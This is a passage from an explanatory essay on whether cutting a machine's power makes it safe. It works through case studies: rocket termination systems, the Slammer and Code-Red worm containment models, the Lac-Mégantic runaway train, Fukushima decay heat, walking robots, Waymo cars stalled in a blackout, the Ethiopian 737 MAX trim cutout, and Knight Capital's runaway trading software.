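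A decision can also take far longer than that, or never come. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course immediately after lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

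SpaceX's Starship made its first full flight on 20 April 2023. The FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, states in its letter closing the investigation that an automatic system issued a destruct command after the rocket left its expected trajectory, and that Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay". The letter does not give the length of the delay. Foust, in *Starship after the dust settles*, reports that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put it at about 40 seconds. Fortune (2023) also cites Musk but gives "nearly a minute". Foust writes that controllers sent the command, which conflicts with the FAA's letter and SpaceX's own statement.

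According to that statement, which Aerospace News reproduces, the rocket broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition and all the detonators fired as expected. If the break-up came 40 seconds after the command, as Musk said, the command was sent at around 197 seconds. Musk also said that the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into the flight, so the command came almost two minutes later. This interval was longer than the notorious 40-second delay, but it does not show a fault, because a rocket that has lost its steering can stay on a harmless course for a while. SpaceX says that the command followed once the rocket had deviated from its trajectory, lost altitude and begun to tumble.

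The fault came after the command. Musk said that the charges took far too long to rupture the tanks, that the system needed more detonating cord, and that thicker air probably helped to break up the rocket as it fell. When O'Callaghan's article was published, no official account had explained exactly what went wrong. SpaceX says it has since improved and requalified the system, and the 63 corrective actions listed by the FAA include further analysis and testing of it.

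Automation had saved the three to five seconds a safety officer would have needed, but the run-down then took 40 seconds. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody. Donald Edberg, who teaches launch vehicle design at Cal Poly Pomona, told O'Callaghan that only the position over the ocean had saved the company. The stop was late by any reasonable design standard, but the inequality still held because the flight path had made the time to harm long enough.

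### Harm that multiplies

A runaway train does no damage until it hits something or leaves the rails. A computer worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, does some damage with every copy, and each copy makes more. If the number of infected computers doubles every d seconds, then a response that takes t seconds lets the number grow by a factor of

2^(t/d)

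The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, someone responding after ten seconds would have faced slightly more than twice as many infected computers as at the start. After one minute they would have faced about 130 times as many, and after two minutes almost 18,000 times as many. Growth continues at that rate only while the worm still finds plenty of vulnerable computers and network capacity. Slammer soon slowed down because it clogged the networks it was using.

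Stopping a worm does not usually involve switching off computers. Network operators deny it another resource, the connection to its next victims. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), calculated how fast such a cut-off has to be. They based their simulations on Code-Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 computers in about 14 hours in July 2001. In their model, an infected computer tries random internet addresses, and the infected share i of the vulnerable computers grows as

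di/dt = βi(1 − i), with β = rN / 2^32

Here r is the number of addresses each infected computer tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable computers, and 2^32 is the number of possible addresses. For Code-Red, with r = 10 and N = 360,000, β is about 0.00084 per second. Early in the outbreak, an infected computer therefore takes about 20 minutes (1/β) to find another vulnerable computer, and the number of infections doubles roughly every 14 minutes.

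The reaction time in the simulations includes the time needed to detect the infection, inform everyone taking part in the defence, and activate the block. Moore and colleagues counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of the vulnerable computers after 24 hours in 95 percent of runs. They used this demanding measure because chance considerably affects how far a worm spreads. Without any defence, a worm like Code-Red infected 55 percent of vulnerable computers after four hours on average, but 80 percent in an unlucky run.

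Two ways of blocking the Code-Red worm gave defenders different amounts of time to react. Blacklisting ignores all traffic from computers known to be infected, and it worked if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. An infected computer takes that long to find a victim, so a slower defence blocks each computer only after it has infected another. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's recognisable code. It gave defenders two hours, because one description of the code works against every copy.

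Faster worms leave much less time to react. To hold a worm that tries 100 addresses a second to 10 percent of its potential victims, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to react within 2 minutes. The simulations do not include Slammer, but comparing doubling times gives a rough estimate. Code-Red doubles almost nine times in the two hours that filtering allows, and Slammer doubles that many times in about 75 seconds. The 20 minutes that blacklisting allows against Code-Red correspond to about 12 seconds against Slammer.

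All these figures assume that every computer on the internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also simulated filtering at only the 100 best-connected internet providers, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths between vulnerable computers. Against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, this defence could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly it reacted, because the worm spread through the remaining 0.3 percent of paths. The first and second premises therefore depend on each other, since a very fast cut-off that misses a few connections can do worse than a slower one that reaches all of them.

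For a worm, detection and decision take up most of the available time, because a filter works almost immediately once applied. Administrators during the Code-Red outbreak responded far too slowly to meet these limits, and most of the affected computers remained vulnerable for 16 days. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment has to work automatically, within minutes, and on nearly all paths, and that some worms would still be too fast for most realistic defences. AI agents are also software and can act at similar speeds. The section on cutting off an AI system covers response times in actual incidents.

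### When only an automatic stop is fast enough

A safety officer who is watching the right screen with a finger on the button still needs three to five seconds to react. Someone who is doing other work, or doubts the alarm, needs minutes. The time available is the time to harm minus the time to operate the cut-off and the time the machine takes to run down. If that is less than the person needs, only an automatic stop can act in time, as with a hand moving into a press or a computer worm as fast as Slammer. In Ohio, people had almost two hours and just managed to stop the train, although a working alerter would have made the chase unnecessary.

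An automatic stop shortens the time needed to detect the danger and decide to stop, and often the time needed to operate the cut-off, but it cannot shorten the run-down. If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand can reach the danger point in 0.2 seconds, no sensor is quick enough. The builder has to fit a better brake, run the machine more slowly, or move the person farther away.

Automatic stops can also trigger when they should not. A blacklist that wrongly includes a healthy computer cuts its owner off from the network, and a termination system that misreads its data would destroy a sound rocket. In 2017, a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Cape Canaveral with an autonomous termination system. Wayne Monteith, the Air Force commander who had approved it, told O'Callaghan that he was confident in the data but still found the launch "very tense".

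Someone also has to decide beforehand what the sensor should treat as a fault. This is easy when the fault is a hand in a light beam and harder with a locomotive, whose designers did not anticipate full brakes and full power at once. It may be impossible for Wiener's bottle factory, since every machine there is running as its owner intended. An automatic stop would have to monitor the sales figures, and the owner would install one only if he had already thought of the danger.

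## Whether the machine is safe without power

The third premise of the switch-off argument is that a machine becomes safe when it loses power or fuel. The premise is false for a rocket in flight, which falls when its engines stop.

Engineers design for a lost supply in two ways. A fail-safe machine goes to its safe state when it loses power or signal. In a lift, for example, an electromagnet holds the brake open against a spring, and the spring closes the brake when the power fails. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, because it has a second supply or a second set of parts. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft has no safe state at 10,000 metres. Such backups make it harder to satisfy the first premise, that people can cut the supply.

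Which design a machine needs depends on what gravity, pressure, heat and surrounding traffic would do if every supply were removed at once. Nothing much happens to a table saw, but a scrapyard crane that lifts with an electromagnet drops its load. A chemical reactor without its cooling pump may go on heating until the pressure bursts it, and a car that loses power in the fast lane may be hit from behind. The assessment has to cover the following hours and days as well as the first seconds, because some machines are harmless at first and become dangerous later. A later section covers the rule on power failure in EU machinery law.

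### The automatic air brake

The automatic air brake on a train is a classic fail-safe device. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes how it works:

1. Compressors on the locomotives supply a pipe that runs the length of the train and keep it at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi). Each car also has its own reservoir of compressed air.
2. To brake, the engineer lets air out of the pipe. A valve on each car responds to the fall in pressure by sending air from the car's reservoir into its brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels.
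3. To release the brakes, the engineer restores the pressure in the pipe, and the valves let the air out of the cylinders.

In a train's automatic air brake, a drop in pipe pressure makes each car brake using air stored on that car. If the train breaks in two, the pipe opens, its pressure falls to zero, and both halves brake. George Westinghouse's earlier design of 1869 sent air through the pipe straight to the brakes, so a burst hose could leave the train without brakes.

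A slow leak can still keep the automatic brake from coming on. Pressure in the pipe fluctuates a little in normal running, and the train would keep braking for no reason if the valves responded to every small drop. They therefore respond only if the pressure falls by about 3 psi a minute or more. In one test, the Board's investigators lowered the pressure in a car's pipe by 80 psi over 75 minutes, just over 1 psi a minute, and the brakes never came on.

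Even brakes that have come on eventually release, because air also leaks from the cylinders. In one earlier runaway the Board investigated, the air brakes released after about seven hours. In another, most of the cars' brake cylinders had lost their air pressure about an hour after an emergency stop.

Heavy lorries avoid this weakness with a parking brake in which air pressure holds back a strong spring. When the air escapes, however slowly, the spring applies the brake. But nobody can move such a vehicle without air, which would be a drawback for railways because they routinely move cars around yards with the air hoses disconnected, as the crew in Ohio did in 2001.

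Trains also have an independent brake and hand brakes. The independent brake acts only on the locomotives and takes its air directly from their main reservoir, so it weakens as the air leaks away. Someone tightens a hand brake by turning a wheel on the car, so it needs no air or power.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train with 72 tank cars of crude oil stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec. The track there slopes down towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. The engineer, working alone, applied the independent brakes on the locomotives and tightened seven hand brakes. He shut down four of the five locomotives and released the automatic brakes.

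Railway rules required the engineer to test that the hand brakes could hold the train by themselves. He did the test with the independent brakes still on, so it could not show whether the hand brakes were enough. He left the lead locomotive running while it was smoking heavily and throwing out drops of oil. He and a traffic controller agreed to deal with it in the morning, and he took a taxi to a hotel.

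Soon afterwards the locomotive caught fire. The locomotive's event recorder, which resembles an aircraft's black box, preserved most of what followed:

| Time | Event | Pressure in brake pipe (psi) | Pressure in locomotive brake cylinders (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:49 | The train stops at Nantes | 82 | 69 |
| 23:03 | The engineer releases the automatic brakes | 94 | 69 |
| 23:40 | A caller reports the fire | | |
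| 23:58 | The lead locomotive shuts down | 95 | 69 |
| 00:05 | Pressure in the pipe begins to fall | 94 | 70 |
| 00:13 | Pressure in the brake cylinders begins to fall | 79 | 69 |
| 00:58 | The train begins to roll | 32 | 27 |
| 01:15 | The train reaches 65 mph and derails in the town | 16 | 14 |

Firefighters had stopped the engine with the emergency fuel cut-off, which put out the fire, and had then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. But the engine also drove the only compressor still working on the train. With the compressor off, air leaked away at about 1 psi a minute, which was within the normal range for the industry and too slow to trigger the automatic brakes.

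The Board calculated that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds and the independent brakes 215,500, so at first the train had 80 percent more than it needed. By 00:58 the force from the independent brakes had fallen to 97,400 pounds, which reduced the total to 146,000 pounds, and the train began to move.

Sixty-three tank cars derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic and spilled about six million litres of oil, which caught fire almost immediately. The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings. The locomotives stayed on the rails and stopped on a rising slope in the eastern part of the town. An hour and a half later, as the wheels and brake shoes cooled, the brakes on the front group lost their grip, and the group rolled back towards the fire until it hit the other locomotives.

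Switching a machine off safely can require knowing what its power is doing, although part of the appeal is that it seems to require little knowledge of what is wrong. At Nantes, the firefighters knew enough to put out the fire, but whoever cut the fuel also needed to know that the engine was holding the brakes on. The railway sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives to meet them. A traffic controller knew that no locomotive was running but assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes, and nobody started another engine.

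The company's chart called for at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length. The Board concluded that this train on this slope needed between 18 and 26, depending on how hard the engineer tightened them. He set seven, and one of those provided no force once the air pressure was gone, because of a worn valve on that locomotive. With enough hand brakes, the train would have stayed where it was even after the firefighters shut everything off.

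The lead locomotive also had a vigilance device similar to the alerter on the Ohio train. Opening the electrical breakers usually cuts the device's power, which makes it apply the brakes, so it is fail-safe. On this locomotive, a previous owner had wired the device directly to the battery, so it kept its power and did nothing when the firefighters opened the breakers. The Board found that five of the eight company locomotives it tested did not brake when the breakers were opened, and that no rule required them to. If the device had lost power too, the train would probably not have moved.

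Two of the locomotives that the engineer had shut down could restart themselves when their brake pressure fell too low, but shutting them down by hand disabled this function. The fuel cut-off set the badly parked train moving, but it was not the only cause of the accident. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor maintenance and weak supervision.

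### Heat after a reactor shuts down

Losing power can stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction, but it can also stop the cooling that the fuel still needs. The reactor produces heat by splitting uranium nuclei, and this stops within seconds when neutron-absorbing control rods enter the core. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power cut drops them in. But the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive, and they keep releasing heat because their decay cannot be switched off.

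Engineers estimate this decay heat with the formula

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

- P₀ is the reactor's heat output before it shut down.
- P is the decay heat.
- t is the number of seconds since the shutdown.
- T is the number of seconds for which the reactor had been running.

The second term in the brackets accounts for how long the reactor ran, because a reactor that started recently has built up fewer radioactive fragments. According to Hokkaido University's technical note *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), the formula applies from one second to about 12 days after shutdown and comes within 20 percent of more detailed calculations.

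A year is about 31.5 million seconds. For a reactor that has run that long, the second term stays close to 0.032, and the formula gives these results:

| Time since shutdown | t^−0.2 | Share of previous power | Heat from a 1,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.000 | 6.4% | 64 MW |
| 1 hour | 0.194 | 1.1% | 11 MW |
| 1 day | 0.103 | 0.5% | 5 MW |
| 10 days | 0.065 | 0.2% | 2 MW |

The 1,000 MW here is heat, not electricity. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives somewhat higher figures of about 7 percent immediately after shutdown, 2 percent after an hour and 1 percent after a day. By either set of figures, the fuel still produces megawatts of heat long after shutdown.

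The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly, because the first term halves only when t becomes 32 times as long. Over the first day, the formula gives a total of about as much heat as the reactor produces in nine minutes at full power. That is harmless if water carries it away, but enough to melt the fuel if it stays in the core.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a large earthquake struck while Units 1, 2 and 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan were running, and the three reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site.

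Unit 1 had been producing 1,380 MW of heat. By the formula, it was still producing about 15 MW when the tsunami arrived, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure. Operators or cooling systems had to replace that water or remove the heat. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's operator, TEPCO, attributes the accident to a failure to do this. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* names the complete loss of generator and battery power at Units 1 to 4 as the main cause.

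Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump, called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of water, condenses, and flows back by gravity. According to the American Nuclear Society, a condenser of this type can run for about eight hours before someone has to refill the tank.

However, the condenser works only while the valves in its pipes are open, and those valves were set to close if their control circuits lost battery power. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls this arrangement "fail-dangerous". The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely when the flood cut off the power, and that the condenser did not work from then on.

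The designers made the valves close on loss of power because the condenser's pipes carry steam from the reactor out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and a broken pipe would release radioactive steam. Closing the valves is fail-safe against a leak but dangerous if the reactor has no other cooling. Whether a valve should close or stay open on loss of power therefore depends on which hazard the designer has in mind. The valves at Unit 1 were designed to contain a leak, but the power cut left the reactor without other cooling.

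The flood also disabled the instruments that would have shown the operators the valves' positions. When some battery power returned that evening, indicator lamps showed that two of the condenser's valves were closed. TEPCO reports that an operator opened them at 18:18 and the condenser produced steam. The steam then stopped, and at 18:25 the operator closed one valve again. He suspected that other valves were still shut or that the condenser had lost its water, and there was no line ready to refill it.

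Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on steam from the reactor. These kept the fuel cool for longer, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 had all melted within days. Unit 5 had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake but still needed cooling. Workers cooled it with power from a surviving diesel generator at Unit 6.

Some newer reactors can cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation for about three days without outside power. This gives people more time to restore a supply, although the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. Making an older reactor safe requires both stopping the chain reaction and keeping the pumps powered.

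### Drones and walking robots

A drone with four rotors stays in the air only while its motors turn. If they stop at a height of 50 metres, it falls for about 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at 31 metres per second (113 km/h), ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 15 metres per second, it lands almost 50 metres further on, so checking that nobody is standing underneath is not enough before cutting the power. An aeroplane can at least glide without its engine, and a helicopter can land using the air flowing up through its rotor.

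Many drones are designed to hover, land, or fly back to where they took off if they lose their radio link. All of these need the battery, so the drone is fail-safe against losing its signal but not against losing power. A parachute can help if it can be released without the drone's main power and the drone is high enough for it to open. Cutting the motors may still be right if the drone is heading for a crowd but is over an empty field, just as a safety officer may destroy a rocket to keep it away from a town.

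A humanoid robot also collapses if its motors lose power, because it stays upright by making constant small corrections. The person most likely to press its emergency stop is someone nearby who has seen it catch a colleague's hand. If the button triggers a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, the 70-kilogram robot could fall on both of them.

In a category 1 stop, the robot would first kneel or sit down and then lose its power. This is better as long as the robot's balance control still works, but in a runaway robot that control may be the faulty part, and an order to kneel could produce some other movement. A separate safety controller can reduce this danger by cutting the power if the robot has not finished kneeling within a few seconds, although the robot may then fall.

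Existing standards leave a gap here. BSI, the British standards body, says a new standard was needed partly because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that actively keep their balance. The standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and another robot standard does not cover industrial workplaces.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright, whether on legs, wheels or something else. An emergency stop that cuts power immediately suits a robot arm bolted to the floor better than it suits these robots, so the committee has to reconsider what the emergency stop button should do.

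The standard is unfinished. Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1* lists it as a working draft in June 2025. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Wider consultation and voting normally follow that stage before publication. A parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer must decide from its own risk assessment whether its robot should kneel, freeze or drop.

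### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

For a car, the obvious safe state is standing still with the brakes on. Designers of self-driving cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that a car makes when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops and how many other cars stop with it.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut that began at a substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Traffic lights went out, but the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, still had power from their own batteries. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

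Waymo explained the cause three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it goes. The blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The staff could not drive the cars away because they only advise a car on the safest action and do not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

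A backlog like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten people each need half a minute per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 cars send requests each minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait five minutes. Staff who cope easily on an ordinary day can therefore fall behind without making any mistakes.

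Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says that they worked in smaller outages. One car waiting for advice at a junction is a nuisance, but many waiting for it at once can block the streets, including for one another. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote staff treat each car separately.

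It is less clear how much harm the stalled cars did. At least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Shane Gusman of the Teamsters union in California warned that stalled vehicles "inhibit emergency response when we need it most" (Fortune, 2025), but unions representing truck drivers oppose driverless trucks, so he had another reason to make the point. The outage itself was jamming traffic across the city, and Waymo's cars were only part of the problem.

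Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it was suspending rides, according to Mission Local (2025). It directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in groups. It did not switch them off, which would have left them where they were. The fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves the design from fail-safe towards fail-operational. Fewer cars should get stuck, but the cars will presumably make more decisions about when to cross without a person checking them.

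### Three classes of machine

These cases suggest sorting machines by what has to happen before someone removes the power.

| Class | What happens if the power just goes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Removing power is enough | The machine comes to rest and stays harmless | Table saw; lift with a spring-applied brake; parked train with enough hand brakes |
| The machine needs a controlled stop first | It falls, drops something, breaks or blocks the way, but could have reached a safe state under power | Cold mill; walking robot; drone in flight; robotaxi in traffic |
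| The machine must keep running | Harm follows because people or equipment still depend on one of its functions | Reactor cooling pumps; airliner flight controls; hospital ventilator |

If a machine is safe without power, its off-switch can be as simple as a plug. A machine that is unsafe without power needs a stopping sequence and enough stored energy to complete it, even if the main supply has failed. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, includes a "normal stop" of this kind. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the robot should stop without unintentionally releasing its load, and the function should discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine stops.

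A machine in the third class needs a working replacement before anyone turns it off. A nurse can switch off a faulty ventilator once another one, or a colleague with a hand-operated bag, is ventilating the patient. The replacement has to be ready beforehand, because a patient who cannot breathe can survive for only minutes.

A machine can change class. A drone is in the first class while it is on the ground, and spent reactor fuel eventually cools enough to need no pump. A designer can also move a machine into an easier class by adding a brake, a parachute or a cooling system that works without power. The engineer at Nantes could have moved his train into an easier class by tightening more hand brakes.

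If a machine in the second class no longer obeys its controls, a controlled stop may be impossible. Cutting the power is then right if the fall or the blockage would do less harm than letting the machine continue. People can make that comparison much better in advance than during an emergency.

A machine may also combine functions from different classes. A reactor's chain reaction can stop at any time, but its cooling has to continue. Separate supplies let people cut off one function without losing the other. On the train at Nantes, the burning engine also supplied air to the brakes, so shutting it down also cut off that supply.

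## What continues after the machine has stopped

If a pump is flooding a cellar, switching it off stops the water from rising. But the cellar is still full, and the water keeps soaking into the walls for days. The fourth premise of the switch-off argument, that a machine's effects end when it stops, is therefore false for this pump, even though the cut-off worked at once.

A machine stops functioning when it can take no new step. It stops acting on the world when nothing it started is still producing effects. If it stops functioning at time t_f and stops acting at time t_a, then

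time from cut-off to last effect = run-down time + (t_a − t_f)

Stored energy lengthens the run-down time and a better brake shortens it, but neither changes t_a − t_f, the time that effects continue after the machine has stopped. For a table saw this time is practically zero, because the cut is permanent but causes no further change. For the pump it is as long as the water takes to drain or dry.

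Continuing effects come in three main forms:

- **Altered physical states.** The machine has moved, heated or opened something, and events go on from there. Water keeps flowing through an open valve after its controller has lost power.
- **Commands already sent.** An order, a payment or a request to change data is on its way to another system, which will carry it out whether or not the sender still has power.
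- **Copies or programs left running elsewhere.** These use other people's hardware and electricity, so cutting the original machine's supply does not affect them.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. One function of its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had run away. MCAS could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and a faulty sensor reading kept triggering it.

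The pilots could use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the crew first countered MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but did not cancel all of its nose-down movement. After MCAS had activated twice, they used the cutout switches, which interrupted it.

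With the motor off, the stabiliser stayed tilted to push the nose down. An aircraft is in trim when it holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. This one was badly out of trim, and the only way to move the stabiliser was to turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, and the force of the air on the stabiliser grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots as at 250 knots.

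The cockpit transcript is in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). According to the summary in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the first officer suggested the cutout at 05:40:37 UTC, the captain agreed, and the first officer said he had done it. At 05:41:09 there was a sound like the pilots folding out the handles of the trim wheel. Both strained to turn it and said it was not working.

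According to The Independent's account of the investigators' preliminary findings, the pilots then switched the motor's power back on to correct the trim electrically, and MCAS forced the nose down again. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the time of the crash as 05:44.

The cut-off worked, and for more than two minutes MCAS could not move the stabiliser. But the pilots needed the same motor to reverse MCAS's changes to the trim electrically, and they could not use it without also restoring power to MCAS.

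Investigators disagree about how far the crew could have avoided this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, objected to the Ethiopian report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes its view that the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". According to the aviation news service AIN (2022), the NTSB reasoned that if the pilots had fully countered MCAS with the electric trim switches, the forces on the control column would have stayed manageable even after the cutout. The NTSB also complained that the draft report did not examine whether the crew understood how speed affects the force needed to move the column and the wheel.

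The Ethiopian investigators put more of the responsibility on Boeing. According to AeroInside, the factors they list include Boeing's failure to give crews procedures for MCAS in training or in the operating manual, and its failure to answer the airline's safety-critical questions. Each side had a national interest, since Boeing is American and the Ethiopian state owns the airline.

On either account, cutting the motor's power leaves the stabiliser in its current position, so the safe sequence is to restore the trim and then cut the power. This resembles a category 1 stop, except that the crew has to restore the trim while the faulty software can still use the motor.

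### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software much more quickly produces effects that continue after it is stopped, because an exchange may carry out an order within a fraction of a second. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, its automatic order router, which usually handled one percent or more of all trading in listed US shares. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

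SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and filled each one by sending one or more "child" orders to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

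In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without limit because its counter was gone.

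SMARS produced over 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

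After trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. It held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code in place on those servers, so further parent orders activated Power Peg there too.

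Undoing the most recent change is often a sensible first response to a software fault, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. Disconnecting Knight's router, SMARS, from the market would have required much less understanding of the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

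When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other companies (a short position), and had to buy them back. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about 7 percent of their combined value.

Part of the reason is probably that Knight had moved the prices itself. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent. When a firm pushes a price up by buying, the price tends to be lower by the time the firm sells.

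Dividing the loss by 45 minutes gives about $10 million a minute, but this doesn't measure what an earlier stop would have saved, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Still, at an even rate of trading, disconnecting SMARS after one minute would have left about 89,000 trades and positions worth roughly $150 million, instead of $6.65 billion. Even then, Knight would have had to deal with every one of those trades, because each involved another party.

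Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013), which requires brokers to control the risks of their direct connection to exchanges.

### What a trading kill function can cancel

European law requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality". The requirement is in Article 12 of RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The British version of the article, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm that it covers to be able to do the following:

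- In an emergency, it must be able to withdraw "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at once, whether from a single trading venue or from every venue it is connected to.
- The orders it can cancel must include those from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients.
- For each order it has sent, it must be able to identify the trading algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible.

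*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes a duty to be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, treats this ability as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

The kill function in Article 12 cancels only unexecuted orders. If a faulty program orders 10,000 shares and has bought 6,000 when someone activates the kill function, the exchange cancels the remaining 4,000, but the firm still owns the 6,000. At Knight, a kill function would have removed the orders still waiting at the exchanges, but it would not have reversed the 4 million trades.

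Cancelling every order can also leave a firm unprotected. If the firm is buying one share and selling a similar one as protection, only the purchase may have gone through when it cancels the sale. The rule's wording, "any or all", at least lets a firm cancel selectively, provided it knows which orders belong together.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, reproduced by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, sets the companion rules for trading venues and requires them to have a kill function of their own. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself. This matters in a runaway because the member's own computers may have failed. The venue must also be able to cancel unexecuted orders if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after its operator or the authorities have suspended trading.

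The rules also allow a venue to cancel or revoke completed trades if its own trading system or its mechanisms for managing volatility malfunction. That clause would not cover a fault in a member's software, such as Knight's.

### Fencing in computer clusters

In clusters of computers, commands can also arrive after their sender has stopped. When several servers share one store of data, two of them may corrupt a file by changing it at the same time, so a lock service permits only one server at a time to change it. If that server stops responding, the service treats it as dead and gives permission to another.

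A server that stops responding may only have paused. If it resumes writing after another server has taken over, both will be changing the same file at once. Engineers prevent this by "fencing" the first server off from the shared data. One method is to cut its power with a remotely controlled switch before the other server takes over, so that the first cannot start any new operations.

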